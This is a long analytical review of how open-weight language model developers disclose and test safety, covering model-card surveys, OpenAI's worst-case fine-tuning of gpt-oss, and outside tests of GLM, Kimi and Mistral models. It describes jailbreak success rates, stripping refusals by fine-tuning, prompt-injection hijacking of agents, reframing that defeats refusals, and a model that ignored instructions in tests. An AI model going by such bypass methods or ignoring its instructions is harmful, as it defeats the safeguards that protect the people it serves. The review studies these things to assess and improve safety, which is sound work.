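Casper and colleagues looked for safeguards that matter particularly for open weights. They ranked organisations on Hugging Face by total downloads as of 15 October 2025, took the top ten that had released a language model or similar general-purpose model that year, and chose the most downloaded 2025 model from each. The ten models were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5, with none from Meta or Mistral. They then read each model's technical report and model card for any mention of five kinds of safeguard.

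| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

The one tampering evaluation was for gpt-oss, which OpenAI fine-tuned for harmful purposes before releasing it.

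The count of six out of ten for data is generous. The documents for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 contain one to three sentences on the subject, those for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 contain about a paragraph, and only IBM's report on Granite has a dedicated section. Some of these passages describe data for later stages of training rather than pretraining. The difference matters because a model that never learned hazardous material is harder to make dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's pretraining data. The model was over ten times more resistant to later attempts to teach it that material than models whose developers had relied on standard post-training methods.

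Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean "not done", and that they did not intend their table as a scorecard. They offer three explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without writing about it, or the methods aren't ready. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since the best known methods fail quickly under attack. It is less plausible for staged release, which only requires giving a few testers early access.

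A developer with a blank in this survey may still have done a lot of other safety work. The researchers left out ordinary refusal and jailbreak tests because these apply equally to closed models. They also left out guard models, so Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA received no mark for the ones they had released to go with the surveyed models.

The researchers also checked six image and video models, most of which other studies had linked to deepfakes. The documents for two of the models mentioned choosing data for safety, but none of the six models' documents mentioned any of the other four safeguards. The lack of disclosure about tampering therefore extends to models that people are known to have misused. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

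A later review of more models reached a similar result. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four and most met none.

RAND's public summary refers to the practices only as "PE1–4" and does not name the family that met them all. gpt-oss is only a guess, though an obvious one given Casper and colleagues' finding. The headline figure also doesn't show how close the other families came, since a family that met three of the four practices and a family that met one would both count as falling short. A developer could also fall short on a practice that matters little for a small or weak model.

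The figure also compares developers' practice with a proposal that the researchers published in May 2026, after all 37 families had been released. It therefore shows how far common practice was from the researchers' recommendations, not that developers broke a rule they had accepted. The review presumably depends on what developers chose to report, so, as with the survey of ten, it is hard to tell what a developer's silence means.

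The evidence that tampering evaluations are rare is fairly good, but it comes from fewer independent sources than it may seem. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, and the Singapore Consensus cites both when it calls the analysis of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning "currently uncommon in practice". The main reason to trust the finding is that developers could easily refute it by pointing to tampering evaluations they had published.

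Developers who want to run these tests have no agreed method for doing so. The Singapore Consensus says it is an open question how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously. Casper and colleagues explain that this is hard because the result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and nobody can try every combination. Attackers can also alter a model in other ways, such as by merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. Two developers could therefore both report a tampering evaluation but have done very different amounts of work.

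### Safety wording in 500 model cards

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found no sign that more popular models come with better documentation, even though more people depend on them. They collected the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched them for keywords in 12 categories of risk, taken from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, whichever type of curve the researchers fitted.

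The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The researchers also converted each card's text into numbers representing its meaning and used them to group similar cards. Several groups corresponded to particular developers.

Nearly all the models (498) had a card of some kind. Three quarters (376) had what Chae and colleagues call safety-specific fields, apparently based on the keyword search. That figure is surprisingly high compared with RAND's finding that most model families met none of its four practices, and much of the difference is due to the keyword list.

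Many of the keywords are very general. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes any word that begins with "capabilit", and the list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would therefore count towards both categories, which were the two most common, with 256 and 288 models. Similarly, a setup instruction that mentions a Python environment would count towards environmental impacts, and a note about synthetic training data would count towards obscene and abusive content. The keywords do not include "safety", "refusal", "jailbreak" or "red-teaming". The 75% figure therefore does not show how many cards report a safety test.

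The keyword problem also weakens the finding about popularity. If half the hits are accidental, they could hide a modest tendency for more popular models to have better safety sections. The sample also contains only popular models, so it can't show whether the top 500 have better documentation than the many thousands below them. Still, the other evidence agrees with the main conclusion. In Casper and colleagues' list of ten heavily downloaded models, what developers wrote about data safety ranged from nothing to a dedicated section.

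Chae and colleagues also criticize the content of the safety sections they read. These often consist of general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content or, in Mistral's case, that it is "not tuned for safety", without describing any test, any observed failure or the conditions under which safeguards stop working. The researchers propose a template in which developers would report how the model responded to direct harmful requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks, and how large the test set was. Numerical safety benchmarks are optional, so a developer could follow most of the template without publishing any. The template gives priority to where a model came from, including whether it learned from another model's outputs.

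Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, a document that lists forbidden uses. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but the researchers did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face could easily miss it. A survey of model cards can therefore record a policy as missing when the developer has one.

If documentation depends mainly on company habits, a few companies could quickly change how well models are documented overall. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample (96 models), so Alibaba could improve the documentation of nearly a fifth of the most downloaded models by adding one good safety section to its standard model card.

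### DeepSeek-R1's late results

DeepSeek-R1 did badly in both the index and the survey of ten, although DeepSeek eventually published some of the most detailed safety results of any open-weight developer. Those results, including the 85.9% rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks, came only with the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, eight months after DeepSeek released the weights.

DeepSeek disclosed this information late, and peer review seems to deserve much of the credit for its release. People who built products on R1 before then did not have DeepSeek's own measurement of how easily the model's safeguards failed.

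DeepSeek's late results could not have earned the index's point for risk evaluation, which requires publication at release. A developer with a zero on that item may therefore have published results late.

Casper and colleagues' survey lists "no mention" for R1 in all five columns, although they chose their models a month after the *Nature* paper came out. The entry can still be correct, because DeepSeek's results cover refusals, jailbreaks and a filter on its own servers, all of which the survey excludes. A reader who saw only that row could easily and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had published nothing about R1's safety.

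### Why the surveys seem to clash

Granite 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 are in both the index and the survey of ten, so readers can compare the two methods on the same models.

| Model | Index total (of 100) | Index: risks and safety measures (of 10) | Survey of ten: data safety | Survey of ten: tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | Dedicated section | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 2 | No mention | No mention |
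| Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | One to three sentences | No mention |

IBM earned the highest transparency score on record, including nine of the ten points for risks and safety measures, although its model's documents do not mention a tampering evaluation. None of the index's 100 indicators covers such evaluations. The researchers designed the index for both open and closed models, and for most of the index's history the main risk of a closed model has been what users can get it to produce through an interface.

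OpenAI, by contrast, scored only 35, well below IBM and AI21 Labs, but it is the only developer in the survey of ten that reported a tampering evaluation. The score is for o3, a closed model, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its training data or size. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, too late to be considered as its flagship model in the index. A company can disclose little about how it builds its models and still publish good safety tests, or the other way round.

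Open-weight developers scored higher on average in 2025, but they rarely report the safety tests most specific to open weights. Readers interested in training data or environmental impact can use the index total. A deployer worried about misuse would learn more from the ten indicators on risks and safety measures, but would have to look elsewhere for tampering evaluations. The total is a particularly poor guide for that deployer because DeepSeek and OpenAI have similar totals (32 and 35), even though DeepSeek earned two of the ten safety points and OpenAI earned seven.

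The surveys also differ in what they compare. Wan and colleagues compared open-weight developers with closed ones, while the other three surveys compared them with a list of things the researchers thought they should report. Open-weight developers can disclose more than closed ones and still fall far short of a recommended standard, especially when the average company in the index scores only 41 out of 100.

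### Releases in 2026

The index and the survey of ten both cover models from 2025, and the newest model in RAND's review dates from April 2026. Developers have released much more capable models since then, and some of them have changed what they publish. The table lists safety information about five releases from 2026 and where it appeared.

| Release | Safety information | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
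| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Pretraining datasets and how the company collected them not disclosed, according to NVIDIA | Moonshot's model card |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | How the company measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits | Launch post |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Release in stages, starting with vetted security partners | A framework that Z.AI co-wrote |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | Areas tested, outside testers, and a study of harmful fine-tuning, without scores | Blog post two weeks after the weights |
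| Large 4 (Mistral) | Average refusal rate on cyber prompts; red-teaming of a version with reduced moderation | Preview and release announcements |

The information about the last four models appeared in launch posts, a later blog post and a policy document. A survey limited to model cards, like Chae and colleagues', would miss any of it that the developers did not repeat in the cards, as would a deployer who reads only the download page. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, links to a separate blog post and a full report, so the absence of a test from the card is weak evidence that Moonshot did not run it.

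Gaps in a developer's model card can still carry over into other companies' documents. NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 to customers and publishes its own card for the model. In that card, NVIDIA lists the collection and labelling of training and testing data as "Undisclosed" and explains that Moonshot's original card omits the pretraining datasets. A customer who gets the model from NVIDIA therefore has no more information about its training data than someone who downloads it directly.

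Moonshot published more about its next model. In October 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) called this part of the launch post "unusual for a model launch" and "frank" in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot gave up a selling point by making its model worse at hacking and announcing this alongside the benchmark gains. That same month, Mistral presented similar hacking skills in Large 4 as an advantage.

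Maier also cautioned that the post was not a technical report. Moonshot had first released the model through its apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. Until then, no outsider could check Moonshot's figures. The most useful check would be to fine-tune the model on hacking data and see how quickly the lost skill returns. If it returns after a few hours of training, the reduction would stop careless users but not a capable attacker.

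Staged release has changed the most since the survey of ten models. In October 2025 none of the ten models' documents mentioned it, and GLM-4.5, Z.AI's model in that survey, had "no mention" in every column. A year later Z.AI, Mistral and Moonshot were giving some users access to new models before releasing the weights. Companies can also use an early API period to find customers and fix bugs, so having one does not prove that a company used the time for safety work. A developer would have to publish what the early testers found and what it changed as a result to show that.

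It is less clear that reports of tests on modified weights have increased. Thinking Machines, with Inkling, and Mistral, with Large 4, both went further than nine of the ten developers in the 2025 survey, but their posts included no numbers that a deployer could compare with another model's.

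## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a release with published worst-case tests

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It also published an estimate of how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger model, which very few open-weight developers do. The documents leave out one important thing, the exact scores that would have stopped the release, but they are detailed enough for outsiders to argue with OpenAI's decision.

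### What OpenAI published

In the model card, which is over 30 pages long, OpenAI reported how the two models handled harmful requests, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, how often they made things up, and how they did on tests of dangerous capability. It also explained why it thought the release was acceptable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper by OpenAI staff, describes the worst-case tests in more depth.

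The card includes some unflattering results. gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers about non-violent illicit activity on OpenAI's older set of harmful requests, but about 31% of its answers in that category were unsafe on a newer set, built from longer conversations that resemble real use. OpenAI said that its recent models scored so well on the older set that the scores no longer showed differences between them, and that it planned to stop publishing those scores.

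Both models were also worse than OpenAI's closed o4-mini at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. On one test, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instructions 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI said that deployers may therefore have less success blocking jailbreaks with written instructions than OpenAI has with its closed models.

### The worst-case tests

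OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI first checked that gpt-oss-120b, as released, was below High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. It then asked whether an attacker could modify the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

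To find out, OpenAI's staff made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused harmful requests and were as capable in biology or hacking as the staff could make them. They did not release these versions. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it had already rated below High. If the modified gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should also be below High, provided the tests measure the skills that matter. For the second question, OpenAI used the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking for comparison.

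| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biological knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
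| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than R1-0528, the only one tested |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not compared |

The modifications barely improved the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network.

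OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and wrote that these findings contributed to the decision to release. In the version published at a machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) instead end the abstract by saying they believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited. This claim is somewhat bolder, because the tests measured the model's capabilities, not how much harm people would cause with it.

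These results are from August 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI believes Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A developer today therefore can't show that a model is safe to release just by showing that it is weaker than the best closed model, because the closed model may itself be above the risk threshold.

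The estimate for gpt-oss may also be out of date, because attackers have had more than a year to build better supporting tools. OpenAI said its hacking scores were probably lower bounds, since the same weights could score higher with such tools.

### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI sought outside criticism of its methods from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR later published its own account, so readers can check some of what OpenAI wrote about the process.

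METR initially saw an early draft of the worst-case paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks, and test transcripts. The draft results and transcripts came from a modified o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR also questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that would improve the tests, that related to catastrophic risk, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

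METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR counts eight in its own table. The most likely reason for the difference is an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. In the model card, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones, but it didn't give a figure for METR alone.

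METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to the other five urgent recommendations. The review seems to have improved the ProtocolQA test, for which METR had asked for extra checks. An earlier version had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. ProtocolQA mattered more than the other biology tests because it was the only one of the original four on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

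OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. Another was to use a more elaborate testing setup for every evaluation. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in part and expected little from doing the rest. Readers may find the second reason weak, but they can assess it because OpenAI published it.

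OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. Wallace and colleagues describe the rating as a "holistic process" that draws on test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them in advance. METR could therefore check whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, but not how far below the thresholds the results were.

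METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, part of its discussion of the missing criteria, compared the published paper with the earlier draft. The agreement therefore limited what METR could tell readers about the issue it was least satisfied with.

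METR has since gained closer access to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR as one of four organisations that will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from a secure site at the company. The remit includes nothing specific to open weights.

### What readers can dispute

A refusal rate can be misleading for an open-weight model. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer. If OpenAI had published only that result, the model would have looked perfectly safe on this test. After OpenAI's staff removed the refusals and improved the model's skills, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

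Refusal rates also depend heavily on which requests the developer picks. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, one of the benchmarks Mistral used for Large 4's refusal figure. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, another benchmark, Inkling scored 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 36%. A developer who published only the StrongREJECT scores would make the two models look equally cautious.

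With gpt-oss, readers can question the reasoning behind the release as well. They can object that millions of dollars is too small a budget for the attacker. METR notes that the exercise excluded better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively for its own work and then released the result. They can also object that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models without modifying those models in the same way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. The bias probably works against OpenAI, since it makes gpt-oss look like a larger step forward than it was.

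Readers can find inconsistencies between the two documents. OpenAI wrote in the card that SecureBio had found the modified gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. Wallace and colleagues reported in the paper that the two models were similar on average across SecureBio's tests. Both statements may be true, because the card also covers manual red-teaming and other tasks, while the paper's average comes from four automated tests. But the claim that gpt-oss is below High depends on a comparison with o3, so it matters whether gpt-oss falls clearly short of o3 or roughly matches it.

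In a smaller discrepancy, the card describes the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus, while the paper describes it as the 80th percentile of expert scores. This one does not change the conclusion, because every model also scored below the median expert's 42%.

As a safeguard, OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biological data. Wallace and colleagues expected the reduction to leave gpt-oss weaker in biology than o4-mini, which had kept the full amount, but the two models performed about equally well once neither refused. This is some evidence against relying on that particular reduction, though a more thorough filter might work better.

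Readers can't repeat most of this work, partly because some of the tests are private. OpenAI also chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what counted as a pass. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, complained in July 2026 that developers measure safety in private "against standards they set themselves". OpenAI largely addressed the complaint about secrecy, but it still set its own standards.

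### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI's second question was whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could do. This is a question about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. A good argument for judging releases this way is that withholding a model prevents very little harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend lighter testing for models well below the frontier.

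Small increases in risk can add up because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every developer accepts a model that scores up to three points higher than the best existing open model on some test of dangerous knowledge, the best open model's score could rise by 30 points after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without any obvious jump, and they write that developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues make the same point and suggest that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

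The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first the main comparison was with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss, which supported its conclusion that the release would not significantly advance the state of the art. The two other companies' releases had strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

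A purely relative rule can also let the least careful developers set the standard for everyone else. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not reported any tampering evaluations for the Qwen3 and R1 models in Casper and colleagues' survey. Under such a rule, a company that tests its models thoroughly may release any model that a company with no published tests has already matched.

A few months after gpt-oss was released, Meta was using it as a baseline. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's open-weight coding model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, and justifies the release on the grounds that it adds no meaningful risk. The report is dated May 2026, but the comparison models are all from 2025, so Meta may have done the testing much earlier. Meta's model raised the baseline little, if at all. It solved 10 of the 40 security challenges in Cybench, compared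 with 11 for gpt-oss-120b, and in the chemical and biological tests it was generally level with the other models or below them.

A fixed ceiling would stop the gradual rise, and OpenAI had one, because it required gpt-oss to be below High as well as close to existing open models. The objection therefore has less force against OpenAI than against a developer that relies on comparison with existing models alone. However, OpenAI has not published the scores that define High, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to the ceiling or how many more small increases it would allow.

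### Whether anyone has followed in 2026

Thinking Machines came close to matching OpenAI's disclosure with Inkling in July 2026. It studied versions of the model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, an approach it credits to OpenAI. It also used four outside testers. FAR.AI looked for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and the other two covered general misuse and vulnerable users. But without scores, readers cannot check the company's conclusion.

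| Release | Tested a version modified for harm? | Published dangerous-capability scores? | Models used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Yes | Yes, including the modified version | o3 and three named open models |
| Code World Model (Meta, report dated May 2026) | No | Yes | Three named open models |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Yes | No | Unnamed open models |

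Thinking Machines also relied mainly on marginal risk. It said that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling might make existing capabilities easier to use. The company did not set a fixed ceiling in its post but said it planned to publish stop conditions in a later framework.

Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.AI, call worst-case tests on modified models "a necessary step for open-weight release". They report that Z.AI finished its safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but do not give the results. Mistral's release announcement for Large 4 also omitted its red-teamers' findings. Other developers may have published more in 2026, since one unnamed model family in RAND's review met all four recommended practices.

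Few developers could repeat all of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI used its own advanced training system and recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set the human baseline for ProtocolQA and another 12 for TroubleshootingBench. A small company would struggle to pay for that, although it could do a cheaper version and hire outsiders for the rest, as Thinking Machines did.

Lack of staff is a less convincing explanation in Meta's case. Meta ran private biology tests and published detailed scores, but left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a model anyone can download, because non-experts can use a version that an expert has modified. Meta acknowledged that a fuller evaluation of hacking ability would include malicious fine-tuning, and said it planned to add those results to future reports.

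## What outside testers can and cannot learn from the weights

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without the developer's help or permission. Several organisations have done this with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026 with very little safety information. Z.AI published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The company also reported no results on hacking ability, refusals, or attacks on the model when it works as an agent, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI ran its own tests in all three areas.

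### Tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. To test the safeguards against helping with hacking, it first wrote 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. CAISI then ran the model as an agent, using tools over many steps, and asked it to build exploits for 10 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious.

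GLM-5.2 answered a larger share of sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, but a smaller share than the other Chinese models. The test measured how fully the model complied but not whether its answers were accurate, so it doesn't show how much those answers would help anyone.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and the agent carries them out. None of the 31 public attacks worked. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open models did, though not as long as the closed US models.

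SaferAI, a non-profit, seems to have reached a harsher verdict. It gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch story. The article does not give the number of tasks, and no refusals in ten would be much weaker evidence than none in a thousand.

The SaferAI result and CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests are probably both right, though they seem to conflict. SaferAI's hacking result matches CAISI's exploit-building test, where the model also refused nothing. The biology results are harder to compare. GLM-5.2 must have declined some of CAISI's questions, since it answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but a model is less likely to refuse "dual-use" tasks, which have legitimate purposes. Z.AI and a critic could therefore both cite accurate results, one to show a high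 refusal rate and the other to show no refusals at all.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on the model's capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI also found the two models similar at hacking, using different tests, so this estimate is fairly solid.

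AISI also let the model attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, roughly where Opus 4.5 does. From both tests, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered these tests.

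A fourth tester, the security firm Irregular, ran its own copy of the model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on short technical tasks. Three of these tasks required the model to exploit a target in several steps and adapt when its first approach failed.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

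Anthropic researchers later used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. If those rates are right, the two-week delay did not produce safeguards that could withstand a casual attacker, although Z.AI may have used the time for something else, such as giving security companies a head start.

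Anthropic sells Claude in competition with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also partly reflects how the two models are released. Anthropic can run filters alongside Claude on its own servers, while someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the safeguards that Z.AI trained into the weights.

The finding that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking has more support. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already rated it the most capable open-weight model in this area. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

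The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack called "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-building tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

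The institutes' main finding was that K3 is "significantly below" the frontier. But K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest hacking model people could already download, and that comparison is more relevant to a decision about releasing weights.

### Tests of Mistral's models

Mistral's models have had less attention of this kind. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each might have been the best open model at hacking when it came out. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and in 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek comparison was part of a federal plan that requires evaluations of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. A European model that does not lead the field may have to wait for volunteers or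 companies with a commercial interest to test it.

Enkrypt AI reported in May 2025 that 68% of its harmful prompts succeeded against two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. Enkrypt sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers. The figure may still be accurate, but it depends heavily on which prompts Enkrypt chose.

In a small study posted on a discussion forum in 2026, one person gave newer Mistral models 30 harmful requests each from StrongREJECT. Mistral Medium 3.5 and a version of Mistral Small, both from that spring, refused 93% to 97% of them, a difference of one request. Ministral 8B, an older small model, refused 77%.

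The tester then gave the models the same requests in a different, fairly simple framing. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the two newer models' scores rose from 0.03–0.04 to about 0.5. Small open models from other companies mostly stayed near 0.04, but the study included no large models from those or other developers to compare with Medium 3.5.

Thirty requests is a small sample, but the change is much too large to be chance. The study also gives deployers a figure missing from Mistral's card for Medium 3.5. It did not test Large 4, so it cannot establish that Large 4 has the same weakness. But it shows that a Mistral model can refuse nearly every plain request and still fail badly under light pressure, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 96.6% that Mistral reported for Large 4.

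### What the weights allow outsiders to check

With the weights, a tester can measure refusals and capabilities under fixed conditions for many developers' models at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes how a developer ran its biology tests on its own model, Beam, and on twelve open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It ran every model three times on each automated test. For tests with free-form answers, it recorded refusals separately from correctness so that a refusal would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

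Outsiders can check a developer's published scores too. CAISI reproduced Z.AI's results on two academic tests before running its own, partly to check that it had set the model up properly. It did the same with one of DeepSeek's scores when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. This works best when the developer explains its method. Z.AI had published the answer format it used for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without that format.

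Measuring what a closed model can do is often harder than measuring what an open-weight model can do, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. CAISI avoided this problem by testing versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public cannot get those versions.

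Outside testers can also use the weights to modify a model and test the result, but few seem to do so. CAISI noted that people can remove GLM-5.2's refusals and called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, but it tested no modified version. AISI did not try to tune the open models for better performance and said its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

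The omission probably matters little for GLM-5.2's hacking scores, since the model wasn't refusing those tasks. It could matter a lot in biology, because refusals can hide what a model has learned, as they did with gpt-oss.

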